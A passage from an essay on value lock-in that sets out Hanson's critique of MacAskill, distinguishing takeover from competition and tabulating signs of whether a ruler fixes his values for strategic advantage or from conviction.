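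Hanson also accuses MacAskill of mixing up two ways values could stop changing. One power might take over and impose its own values, or competition among many powers might gradually favour whichever values are fittest. Strategic reasons for fixing values arise mainly under competition, while conviction matters most when one power takes over. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his 2025 essay, asked whether natural selection among several undying institutions with conflicting values would keep the future open. It might if the institutions could defeat one another, but if each could defend its territory forever, all their values could survive.

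MacAskill's 2022 book favoured a central power strong enough to limit competition between values while people reflected on them. Hanson thinks that such a power could itself fix values in place. Anyone who tried to stop rivals from fixing their values for advantage would face the same danger. An authority strong enough to prevent this everywhere would have no rivals, and nobody could stop it from acting on its convictions.

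### Telling the motives apart

A ruler who fixes his values for advantage should behave differently from one who does it from conviction.

| | For advantage | From conviction |
|---|---|---|
| **Publicity** | Shows rivals the change and helps them check it | May not care whether rivals know |
| **Timing** | Acts before a negotiation, while rivals still matter | Acts as soon as he can, even after he has won |
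| **Content** | Goes beyond his earlier views, but only on matters that rivals can affect | Matches his earlier views, including on private matters |
| **Substitutes** | Accepts a delegate or treaty that would win the same terms | Turns them down |

No single sign is conclusive about why a ruler fixed his values. A zealot may announce his new certainty to win converts. A ruler who fears that a rival will persuade him may keep the change secret, even though the rival is the reason for it. A strategist can also fake conviction, perhaps by letting his rivals discover his new values in a way that looks accidental.

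Exaggerating one's values reveals more about the motive. If Ann has always said that $60 would be fair and suddenly can't bear to accept less than $80, Ben has reason to suspect that she chose the figure to influence his offer. But knowing this helps him little if the change is real, since she will refuse a lower offer whatever her reason for changing.

Whether a ruler would accept a substitute for fixing his values is probably the most useful sign of why he wants to fix them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes people who are willing to cooperate with others like themselves but treat each other as threats because they can't see one another's preferences. If one of them uses an AI agent with a visible restriction that prevents it from cheating, the other can rely on it without knowing her preferences. A ruler who wants only to be trusted should welcome such an agent,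 because it gives him the same benefit and leaves him free to change his mind, a freedom that a zealot wants to get rid of.

A rival could test why a ruler wants to fix his values by first offering him an enforceable treaty. If he signs the treaty, trusts it and still fixes his values, he probably isn't doing so to secure its terms. Refusing wouldn't settle his motive, because he may doubt that the treaty would hold.
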